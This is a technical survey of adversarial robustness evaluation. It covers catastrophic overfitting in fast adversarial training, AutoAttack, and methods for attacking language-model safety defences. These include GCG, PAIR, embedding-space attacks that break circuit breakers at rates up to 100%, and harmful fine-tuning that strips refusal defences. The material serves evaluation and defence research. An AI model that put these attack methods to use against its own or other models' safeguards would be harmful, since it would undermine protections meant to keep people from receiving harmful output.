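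To show how much the choice of threshold matters, Pan trained with thresholds of 8 and 10, using the same seed for the random choices in training. The two runs were identical through epoch 18. With a threshold of 8, the reset came at the first abnormal epoch, and the model's final accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.61%. The reset came one epoch later with a threshold of 10, and final accuracy was 7.94%.

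A delay of one epoch matters this much because the backup, which is an average of past weights, also deteriorates. With a decay of 0.9995, weights from the latest epoch make up about 17% of the average, and weights from the latest two epochs about 32%. If the reset comes one epoch late, the restored average can therefore contain almost twice as much of the collapsed model.

Setting the threshold too low did much less damage. At 5, all four seeds finished between 50.43% and 50.72%. At 3, the rule made several unnecessary resets in each of three runs, but they still finished between 49.90% and 50.54%. At 12, one of two runs was lost. From these results, 5 looks safer than 8, which is only 1.6 points below the smallest collapse Pan observed. The standard error of an accuracy measured on 1,000 images is also about 1.6 points, although using the same images each time removes some of that noise.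 Another dataset or training method would need its own threshold, as Li and colleagues found with CIFAR-100.

Most of the improvement comes from the reset. Resetting the vulnerable seed at epoch 18, without using any probe, gave 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas detecting the drop and changing the training loss in response gave 7.05%.

A reset also works only if the averaged weights are still robust. In plain FGSM training, the average eventually deteriorates along with the weights. The reset rule reached only 38.34% there, hardly better than the 37.28% Pan and Yao obtained for this method by keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score.

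| Method | Images | Attack | Frequency | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | One training minibatch | PGD-5 | Every epoch | Sudden drop | Stop and keep the earlier model |
| Li and colleagues | Random validation batch | PGD | Every 20 batches | Drop of 10 points | Train on PGD-10 for a while |
| Tsiligkaridis and Roberts | First few training batches | Two-step Frank-Wolfe | Every epoch | Low distortion | Add two attack steps |
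| Pan | 1,000 validation images | PGD-10 | Every epoch | 8 points below the best | Reset to averaged weights |

### Failures that the probe missed

All of these methods can miss a model whose gradients misdirect both the training attack and the probe. Pan and Yao's benchmark probably contains an example. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images. With ELLE, a single-step method that encourages a locally linear loss, the selected models averaged 50.74% on test images under PGD-10 but only 32.46% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack scores had a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three seeds. Two runs at about 47% and one failed run at about 3% would produce this mean and standard deviation. If so, the failed model still scored about 47% under PGD-10, and selecting by PGD-10 accuracy would not have excluded it.

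Pan reports two failures. One collapsed checkpoint had a validation accuracy of 43.2% under PGD-10 but an AutoAttack accuracy of 7.5%. A healthy plain FGSM model scores about the same under PGD-10, so no sensible threshold would have caught the collapse, although Pan's comparison of gradient directions did. Pan's PGD-3 result shows that using only three steps would have been worse.

In the second case, validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high until the end of training, at 59.2%, while test accuracy under PGD-50 fell to 25.6%. Clean accuracy rose to 92.6%, far above the roughly 80% that Pan's robust models reached. Pan attributes this to the model having memorised the validation set.

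This is puzzling, because the 1,000 validation images were not among the 49,000 used for training. The attacks also differed, with ten steps on the validation images and fifty on the test images. Gradient masking that defeats ten steps but not fifty could produce a similar gap. But the gradient directions looked normal on the validation images, which makes some difference between the two sets of images a more likely explanation. Running PGD-50 on the validation images and PGD-10 on the test images would distinguish between the two explanations.

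A stronger attack on fresh images would have easily revealed the second failure, whatever its cause. It therefore makes sense to keep a second set of images that is not used for stopping, resetting or choosing a checkpoint, and to attack it with more steps at the end. Unusually high clean accuracy is also a reason to look more closely.

### How much four successful runs prove

Pan's four guarded runs on CIFAR-10 all ended robust, but this is weak evidence about how often the method fails. If each run independently collapses with probability $q$, then all four survive with probability $(1-q)^4$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

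$$(1-q)^4=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/4}\approx 0.53$$

Four clean runs with the guard are not enough on their own to establish that it helps. Two of four runs collapsed without it, and a method that collapses in 53% of runs would still produce four clean runs about one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that the collapse rate is below 10% would take 29 clean runs in a row, and showing that it is below 5% would take 59.

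The two runs from the same seed are better evidence, because they differed only in the threshold and ended 43 points apart. Pan instead relies on the fact that healthy guarded runs never came close to the threshold. This suggests that false alarms are rare, but it doesn't show how often a new run would collapse or whether the reset would help it recover.

Matching runs by seed can also mislead. Pan found that adding probes inside an epoch changed which seeds collapsed, because the probes altered the sequence of random numbers that training used. Giving the probe its own random number generator should avoid this. Otherwise, someone could add a probe to a run that used to collapse, see that it no longer does, and wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away.

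### Probing a language model during training

For a language model trained with CAT, the closest counterpart to these probes is a longer version of CAT's ten-step embedding attack. It would take 100 steps within the same perturbation budget, on harmful requests and target answers held out from training. Xhonneux and colleagues already ran a 100-step attack on their trained models, so tracking would mean repeating it at intervals during training.

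With 40 requests, such a probe needs 4,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes per checkpoint. A whole CAT run takes about 234,000 passes, so each checkpoint adds roughly 3.4%, and ten checkpoints would add about a third. These figures cover only the attack. A trainer could score the attack by the probability of the harmful target answer, which requires almost no further computation. Measuring the attack success rate would also require generating answers and having a judge assess them.

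This would test for the kind of collapse seen in image models, but not for weaknesses to attacks that use text. Testing for those requires a discrete attack, which is far too slow to run often. Running full GCG on 40 requests would take more than ten million forward passes, about 44 times as many as the entire CAT run. For a model with seven billion weights, testing a single checkpoint this way would occupy one GPU for about 13 hours. PAIR could take up to 2.4 million forward passes for the same 40 requests.

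A compromise that takes less compute is to adapt R2D2's pool of attack strings. The trainer could keep one string for each of the 40 requests and improve it with five GCG steps at every checkpoint, without training on it. This would take about 103,000 passes per checkpoint, which is still 44% of a CAT run. A reasonable schedule would run the embedding probe often and run text attacks only on the final model and perhaps one or two earlier checkpoints.

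The thresholds from image models don't work here. With 40 requests and a true success rate of 12.5%, the standard error is about five points, so a trigger of eight or ten points would produce frequent false alarms. A jump from 10% to 90% would still be obvious. The trainer should also track answers to harmless requests, because a model that starts refusing everything will look more robust on this probe.

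Zhu and Rao's tracking of BERT on test reviews comes close to such a probe, but their test attack used no more steps than the training attack, so a model could have defeated both by masking its gradients. The Gemma model that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with a one-step attack would be a better model to test with a stronger probe, but they published only its final GCG score.

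## Comparing weak attacks with strong ones

A training run can look healthy at every probe and still end in a fragile model, so the finished model needs its own test. The simplest one is to attack it several times, with more effort each time, and see how far its robust accuracy falls. No attack can do more damage than the worst allowed change, so every score is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. If the strong attack covers everything that the weak one tries, then

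$$\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under the strong attack}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under the weak attack}$$

If accuracy falls from 80% under the weak attack to 5% under the strong one, the weak attack missed adversarial inputs for at least 75% of the images. A small fall does not prove that the model is robust, because both attacks may have missed the same inputs.

### Why one full step can miss

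Suppose that an attacker can change an image in only one direction. Let $t$ be the size of the change, from 0 for the original image to 1 for the whole budget, and let the model's loss be

$$L(t)=4t(1-t),\qquad L'(t)=4-8t$$

At $t=0$ the gradient is 4, so FGSM increases $t$ by one full step, to $t=1$. The loss there is 0, the same as at the start, so the attack seems to have no effect.

PGD with steps of 0.25 first moves to $t=0.25$, where the loss is 0.75 and the gradient is still positive. The next step reaches $t=0.5$, where the loss has its maximum of 1 and the gradient is zero, so the attack stops.

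A random start doesn't help FGSM in this example. A full step overshoots to 1 from any point below 0.5, and to 0 from any point above it. FGSM fails here because its step is too long, as it did on Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's collapsed network. A single step of 0.5 from the original image would have found the maximum. Trying several step lengths is therefore a useful first check, and it needs one gradient per image and one extra forward pass per length.

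A small change to the curve defeats PGD as well. If the loss dips slightly just after $t=0$ before it rises, the gradient at 0 is negative. Both attacks then step below 0 and are clipped back to 0, so neither raises the loss. The evaluator sees no gap between the attacks, even though there is still an adversarial input at $t=0.5$.

### When an attack raises accuracy

An attack on a classifier should lower its accuracy or leave it unchanged, but *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports a case where an attack raised it. The paper describes a large network trained on FGSM examples from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, and 88.7% of the same images after an FGSM attack with a budget of 8/255.

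"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" describes label leaking, which can inflate a model's accuracy on images attacked with FGSM. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the change it makes to an image contains information about that label. The change is simple and predictable enough that a network can learn to recognise it. The paper counts a label as leaked if the model classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the correct label, but misclassifies the version made without it. Giving the attack the model's own predicted label instead prevents this. Multi-step attacks showed no such effect, presumably because their changes vary more.

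Preventing label leaking doesn't make a model robust. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on a one-step attack that doesn't use the correct label and instead pushes each image towards the class the model rates least likely. Accuracy under this attack was 73.4%, a little below the clean accuracy of 77.3%, as one would expect from a robust model. But ten small steps of the same attack cut the accuracy of a network trained this way to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training.

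Leaking can also be too rare to notice from overall accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined a handwritten-digit classifier that Goodfellow had trained earlier and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Accuracy still fell because the attack fooled the model on many more images than that.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, propose a similar explanation for catastrophic overfitting, comparing a collapsed model to one with a backdoor. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a pattern, called a trigger, to some training images, so that the model later gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM's changes to images of one class share a faint common pattern, which a collapsed model uses as a trigger for the correct class. One of their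 collapsed models, trained on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 16/255, was 39.40% accurate on clean images, 47.41% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD-10.

To test the idea, they kept a running average of FGSM's changes for each class and added a term to the training loss that pushes new changes away from that average. With this term, none of their runs on two networks and two datasets collapsed. This is decent evidence for the shared pattern, although the term might stabilise training for some other reason.

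The model with the striking FGSM score is weaker evidence than it looks. Random noise alone raised its accuracy to 52.36%, more than FGSM did. This model had trained only on altered images, so it may have been bad at unaltered ones. In the other three collapsed models that Zhao and colleagues trained with a random start, FGSM accuracy was slightly below clean accuracy. That fits Pan's simpler suggestion that after a collapse the FGSM step does almost nothing and the model in effect trains on clean images.

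These explanations differ on what the model has learned, but each implies that if accuracy under an attack is close to or above clean accuracy, the attack has probably stopped working and the score is not evidence of robustness.

### Results that a working attack shouldn't give

Athalye and colleagues, in their 2018 study of defences that relied on gradient masking, listed five results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

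- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks, which search more thoroughly.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no budget fails on some inputs. Without a budget, an attacker can replace the whole image with one from another class.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where a gradient attack found none.
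- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, although it contains every change that the smaller budget allows.

On a model that has collapsed through catastrophic overfitting, multi-step attacks do far better than one-step attacks. Multi-step attacks should do better, but not by this much, so someone who checks only whether one-step attacks beat multi-step ones would miss the collapse.

The test with a larger budget needs a multi-step attack. Under a one-step attack, the accuracy of Kurakin and colleagues' undefended network rose from 27.2% at a budget of 8/255 to 29.5% at 16/255. A one-step attack always uses its whole budget, so doubling the budget moves it to a different point without widening its search. Under the multi-step version, the same network's accuracy fell steadily, from 23.3% at 2/255 to 0.7% at 16/255.

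### How large a gap is normal

Multi-step attacks also beat FGSM on models that are truly robust. Pan found gaps of 15 points between FGSM and PGD accuracy in healthy training runs, so a gap of that size is no sign of a collapse. With a larger budget, the normal gap can be larger still. These are the final CIFAR-10 results of Zhao and colleagues for one network with a budget of 16/255:

| Single-step training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
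|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start (collapsed) | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Random start, extra loss term | 73.34% | 44.15% | 33.99% | 24.04% | 21.00% | 14.76% |
| Start from earlier changes (collapsed) | 88.07% | 80.03% | 11.40% | 6.75% | 3.74% | 0.08% |
| Start from earlier changes, extra loss term | 59.69% | 42.02% | 37.25% | 32.20% | 30.99% | 22.19% |

The stable model in the second row is 23 points less accurate under PGD-50 than under FGSM. The accuracy that remains under the strongest attacks distinguishes it from the collapsed models. Its FGSM accuracy is also much lower than theirs, so ranking the four models by FGSM accuracy would put the two collapsed ones on top.

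An evaluator learns more by comparing two multi-step attacks. In the four runs that Pan protected with weight resets, accuracy under PGD-50 was only 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than under PGD-10, and at most 0.15 points lower than under PGD-20. More steps of the same attack would probably lower accuracy very little. However, AutoAttack lowered these models' accuracy by about another four points, so PGD-50 had missed some successful attacks. For two unprotected runs that collapsed, the difference in accuracy between PGD-50 and AutoAttack was 17 to 18 points.

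Carlini and colleagues recommended a general version of this check in 2019. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) recounts their advice to plot the attack's success against the number of steps and make sure that doubling the steps doesn't raise it. Few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

The comparison can miss a collapse if the stronger attack is still too weak. Pan's PGD-3 attack takes three steps of 2/255, so it can move a colour value by at most 6/255 from where it starts, while the budget is 8/255. The collapsing model scored 86% under this attack. Accuracy under both FGSM and PGD-3 rose during the collapse, so an evaluator who compared only these two attacks would have noticed nothing wrong.

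Pan's own criterion for a collapse is that validation accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%. It doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Like the probes during training, it misses any collapse that PGD-10 doesn't reveal.

### More effort against a language model

For a language model, the number of steps is only one part of an attacker's budget. The attacker can also try more candidates at each step, start again from another point, or let the model answer the same request many times. One harmful answer is enough, so repeated attempts matter a lot. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

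$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p=5\%$, the chance that at least one of $n=20$ attempts succeeds is 64%. A defence that stops 95% of single attempts would then fail on most requests against an attacker who tries each one twenty times.

The re-evaluation of a defence called circuit breakers shows how much the attacker's effort can matter. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to avoid adversarial training altogether. Instead of training the model against attacks, they changed its internal activations on harmful text so that it could no longer use them to write a harmful answer. Their method minimises

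$$c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_0(x_s),h(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\lVert h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\rVert_2$$

where $h_0$ gives the original model's activations, $h$ gives those of the model in training, $x_s$ is harmful text and $x_r$ is text on which the model should behave as before. The first term makes the activations on harmful text perpendicular to the original ones. The ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, stops the push once they are. The second term keeps the other activations where they were. The weight $c_s$ falls by half during training while $c_r$ rises from zero to the same value. The whole procedure takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

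The first results were very good. On Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%, and the prefilling attack's from 84.9% to 3.3%. Zou and colleagues also tried an embedding-space attack, which added vectors to the request and adjusted them by gradient descent, with no limits on their values, to make a compliant answer more probable. This attack succeeded on 80.4% of requests against the ordinary model and 9.6% against the defended one.

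Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the embedding attack with three changes. First, they replaced ordinary gradient descent with signed steps, as in PGD, because the original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate. Second, they started the attack from a meaningful sentence instead of a repeated filler token. This fixed a problem in which the model often produced the compliant opening that the attack aimed for and then went on with more filler. Third, they had the model answer after every five steps, for 20 answers per request, and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

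| Embedding attack on circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes alone raised the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B more than fivefold, with no extra compute. Schwinn and Geisler didn't tune any settings and used the first starting sentence they tried. The original success rate was low mainly because the attack was badly set up.

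The final step to 100% is a little harder to interpret, because twenty answers also give the judge twenty chances to make a mistake. By the formula above, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers would flag at least one of twenty harmless answers 64% of the time, if its errors were independent. Schwinn and Geisler checked a sample by hand and found one answer that the judge had wrongly called harmful, but other answers to the same request really were harmful. They also found that three of 20 answers the judge had called harmless were harmful. Because the judge errs in both directions, the exact figure of 100% is uncertain, but the original claim still doesn't hold.

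In the original results, an embedding attack with no limit on perturbation size succeeded only 80.4% of the time against ordinary Llama-3-8B, which has no defence against such an attack. This should have raised doubts about the attack before anyone used it to measure a defence. Schwinn and Geisler's version succeeded 100% of the time against three models without circuit breakers.

### Why an attack with no budget should succeed

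An attacker who can change an image without limit can simply replace it. The corresponding argument for language models is strong but not conclusive. Llama-3-8B represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the attacker can choose all of them freely. At ordinary 16-bit precision, this gives the attacker more than 65,000 bits of choice per token, compared with 17 bits when choosing from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The attacker can also reproduce the vectors of any text, including text that already contains the desired answer. A model that can still write harmful answers will almost certainly write one for some choice of vectors.

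But a model might have lost the ability to write such answers. A program that always prints the same sentence resists every attack, and a model could likewise resist attacks on one narrow topic while remaining useful elsewhere. Schwinn and Geisler therefore admit that the expectation of 100% may not carry over directly from image classifiers, and treat the embedding attack as a sanity check. If the score is far below 100%, the evaluation needs a stronger attack or evidence that the model has lost the ability.

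A 100% success rate in embedding space is also weak evidence about a model that people reach only through text, because they can't submit vectors. That rate is compatible with GCG's 2.5%, and even with no text attack succeeding. Text attacks did succeed against circuit breakers once attackers designed them for that defense. Embedding attacks are a realistic threat mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Zou and colleagues also called the embedding attack unrealistically strong for language models.

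A later defence shows how hard the intermediate scores are to interpret. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) trains a model to represent a harmful instruction the same way as a similar instruction that it would answer safely. The strongest version, AdLIRA, alternates between training the middle layers to make harmful instructions look harmless to the later layers and training the early layers to find new representations that bring the harmful behaviour back.

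They tested it with an embedding attack intended as an upper bound on what attackers could do. It gives the attacker control of anything from one thirty-second of the embedding's dimensions to all of them. With full control, the success rates were:

| Model | No added defence | Circuit breakers | AdLIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.3% | 93.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 65.6% | 28.1% |

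On Gemma, AdLIRA blocked more attacks when the attacker had full control than the other defences did when the attacker controlled only one thirty-second of the dimensions. This is a large improvement under the same attack, but AdLIRA might stop fewer than 72% of the best embedding attacks on Llama, because a gradient search can miss attacks that would succeed. Easley and Farquhar's attack succeeded only 65.6% of the time against circuit breakers on Llama 3.1, while Schwinn and Geisler's had reached 100% against the same defence on Llama 3. The comparison is loose because the models, training runs and judges differ, but it suggests that Easley and Farquhar's search misses some successful attacks. Running Schwinn and Geisler's attack against AdLIRA would be an obvious next test.

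### Success as a function of compute

Counting steps doesn't work when one attack's step takes a hundred times as much computation as another's. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic operations of a computer. A forward pass through a model with $N$ weights on a text of $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ of them. For each number of steps $\lambda$, they calculate the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded,

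$$\hat R(\lambda)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\text{attack on request } i \text{ succeeds within } \lambda \text{ steps}]$$

and plot it against the average computation spent by then. The curve separates a model that complies at once from one that gives in on the tenth attempt. If an evaluator reports only the success rate after ten attempts, both score 100%.

One study compared GCG, PAIR and a template attack that wraps each request in one of eight fixed disguises. Between the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion weights, the computation GCG needed to succeed on half the requests rose twentyfold, from 20.0 to 399.7 trillion operations. For the template attack, it rose only from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion. Most of GCG's increase comes from the larger model's size, since each pass through it takes about 14 times as much computation. The twentyfold rise therefore doesn't mean that the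 larger model is twenty times harder to fool.

Robustness curves can also cross as the attack budget grows. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and a version of it with additional safety training. Under PAIR, the ordinary version was more robust at low budgets, and the safety-trained version was more robust at higher ones. An evaluator who tested only one budget could have found either model more robust, depending on the budget chosen.

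An attack that uses more computation isn't always stronger, though. On ordinary Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests within ten steps, PAIR on 98% and the template attack on 86%, although GCG's steps take by far the most computation. Extra PGD steps continue the same search, but GCG and PAIR search different sets of texts. An evaluator therefore needs to compare different kinds of attack and also raise the budget within each kind.

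Ten steps is also very few for GCG, which usually runs for 500. Ehghaghi and colleagues list the computation needed to break half the requests as infinite if an attack didn't break that many within ten steps. For GCG, an infinite value means only that a very short run didn't reach half. Its success rate on Qwen3-4B might have kept rising with more steps, but the published curve stops too early to tell.

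### Defences that wear off with more training

Someone who has a model's weights can train it on harmful examples until it stops refusing, without needing a clever prompt. Several defences are designed to make this kind of fine-tuning fail. The attacker's budget is the number of training steps.

Two of the defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested, Booster and CTRAP, are quite similar to single-step adversarial training. Both prepare the model by simulating a single step of harmful fine-tuning. Booster tries to make that step less effective, and CTRAP tries to make it ruin the model's general abilities. Neither training objective covers the thousands of steps that an attacker might take afterwards.

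Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four open models and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for 72 runs in all. Every run trained the model on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. At 21 points in each run, they gave the model 1,000 new harmful requests and scored how useful its answers would be to the person asking, on a scale from 0 to 1.

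All 72 defended models ended more harmful than they started, by 0.372 on average. Counting any increase as a successful attack is generous to the attacker, since the smallest increase was only 0.022. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness also rose within the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model, so the defences often didn't delay the attack by much either.

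A defence called VAA did much better on Zephyr-7B, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model was less capable even before the attack, answering 42.5% of general test questions correctly, compared with 66.4% for ordinary Zephyr. After the attack at the highest learning rate, it answered 37.8% correctly. With the same defence on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, about what guessing would give on four-choice questions. An evaluator who tracked only harmfulness would have concluded that the defence had recovered, when the attack had mostly broken the model.

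Each combination had only one run per learning rate, and three epochs is a short attack. VAA's result on Zephyr could therefore be durable protection or a longer delay. Running the same attack for a few thousand more steps, and repeating it with other random seeds, would help distinguish the two.

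## AutoAttack and other fixed sets of attacks

An evaluator who compares weak attacks with strong ones still has to choose step sizes, a loss and a number of restarts, and a bad choice can make a fragile model look robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes most of these choices. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so anyone can run the same test on an image classifier without tuning the attacks. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

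Two of the four are improved versions of PGD. The others, FAB and Square, search in different ways.

### Automatic step sizes

Auto-PGD, or APGD, starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, twice the perturbation budget, and shortens them when progress stalls. Each update first computes an ordinary PGD step to a point $z^{k+1}$ and then mixes in part of the previous move:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_S\big(x^k+0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k)+0.25\,(x^k-x^{k-1})\big)$$

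In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved at that check. After each halving, it continues from the best point found so far. The early steps are long enough to explore the whole budget before shorter steps refine the best result.

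In the earlier example with the loss $4t(1-t)$, FGSM overshot the maximum at $t=0.5$ and ended at $t=1$. APGD also overshoots to $t=1$, but its second update brings it back to exactly 0.5. It won't usually land exactly on the maximum, but repeatedly halving the step size makes any overshoot small.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the usual cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The exceptions were mainly models with gradient masking, on which a constant step of $2\varepsilon$ worked best. But the average gain was small. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the PGD version that most often did best and 54.00% under APGD. Changing the loss as well lowered it to 48.53%.

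### A loss that rescaling can't flatten

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the model gives the correct class a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0 and the whole gradient nearly vanishes. A computer may round it to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any of the model's decisions.

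The gradients of one published CIFAR-10 defence were zero for almost every colour value, and PGD barely worked until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant. Without that division, APGD with cross-entropy left the model at 79.67% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%. The full AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 40.22%.

Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

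$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by a constant scales both equally, so the loss stays the same. If the logits are 10, 8 and 2 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is $-2/8=-0.25$. If they are 1,000, 800 and 200, it is still $-0.25$, although the second-best class now has a probability of about $10^{-87}$ and the cross-entropy gradient is useless. The DLR loss is positive only when the model's answer is wrong, so its sign also shows whether the attack has succeeded.

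AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and nine times with a version of DLR that aims for a particular wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The attack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. Targeting made the attack much stronger on some models. One model's accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one.

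### An image has to survive all four attacks

FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It repeatedly treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. It succeeds if the change it finds fits within the budget. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, so it still works when a probability is saturated. Square uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

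AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\prod_{a=1}^{4}\mathbf 1[\text{attack } a \text{ fails on image } i]$$

An image that the model already misclassifies counts as a failure. So does an image on which any of the four attacks succeeds, even if the other three fail, because robustness requires that no allowed change fools the model.

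Five of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested show how much this matters. One is a random-start FGSM model by Wong et al. The others come from defences by Wang and Zhang, Xiao et al., Chan et al., and Pang et al.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 83.34% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% | 46.06% |
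| Wang and Zhang | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

On the model by Pang and colleagues, APGD with cross-entropy almost never succeeded, while the targeted DLR version succeeded on every image. Averaging the four attacks would give this model a robust accuracy of 31%, although the correct figure is 0%. On Wang and Zhang's model, the combined score is lower than any single attack's score because different attacks succeeded on different images.

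Targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four. Across all the deterministic models, its score was never more than 12 points above the best attack's. The largest gaps for the other three were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

### What happened to published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of one handwritten-digit classifier fell from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original result, which came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

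Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, so drops of a point or two may mean little. Adversarial training held up well. The model by Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and several later defences reported to beat it turned out to be considerably less robust. The model by Wong and colleagues lost less than three points, so most of its reported robustness was real.

### Fast training methods under AutoAttack

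In their 2026 benchmark, Pan and Yao applied the same test to 21 training methods, most of them fast. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with each method, using three random seeds and no extra data.

For 19 of the 21 methods, accuracy was between 2.0 and 6.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50. The gap was 13.1 points for SSAT and 14.7 for ELLE. These are the means and standard deviations for both, along with LIET, a strong single-step method, and PGD training with weight averaging:

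| Method | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Constraint-relaxation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 54.17 ± 0.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 50.51 ± 0.16% |
| LIET | 55.97 ± 0.19% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 49.93 ± 0.15% |
| SSAT | 51.46 ± 0.57% | 38.33 ± 1.55% | 38.32 ± 1.53% |
| ELLE | 47.19 ± 8.82% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 39.77 ± 12.77% |

PGD-50 can rank even healthy models incorrectly. LIET is 1.8 points ahead of PGD training under PGD-50 but half a point behind it under AutoAttack.

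SSAT's AutoAttack scores vary little between seeds, so a single bad run can't explain its large gap. All three models must have had weaknesses that PGD-50 missed. The large gap didn't appear on CIFAR-100, where SSAT's gap was 4.3 points, compared with 5.8 for LIET.

ELLE's large spread fits the single failed seed suggested earlier, and the benchmark's averages are enough to infer each seed's scores. If two seeds score $h$ and the third scores $f$, the mean $m$ and the sample standard deviation $s$ are

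$$m=\frac{2h+f}{3},\qquad s=\frac{|h-f|}{\sqrt3}$$

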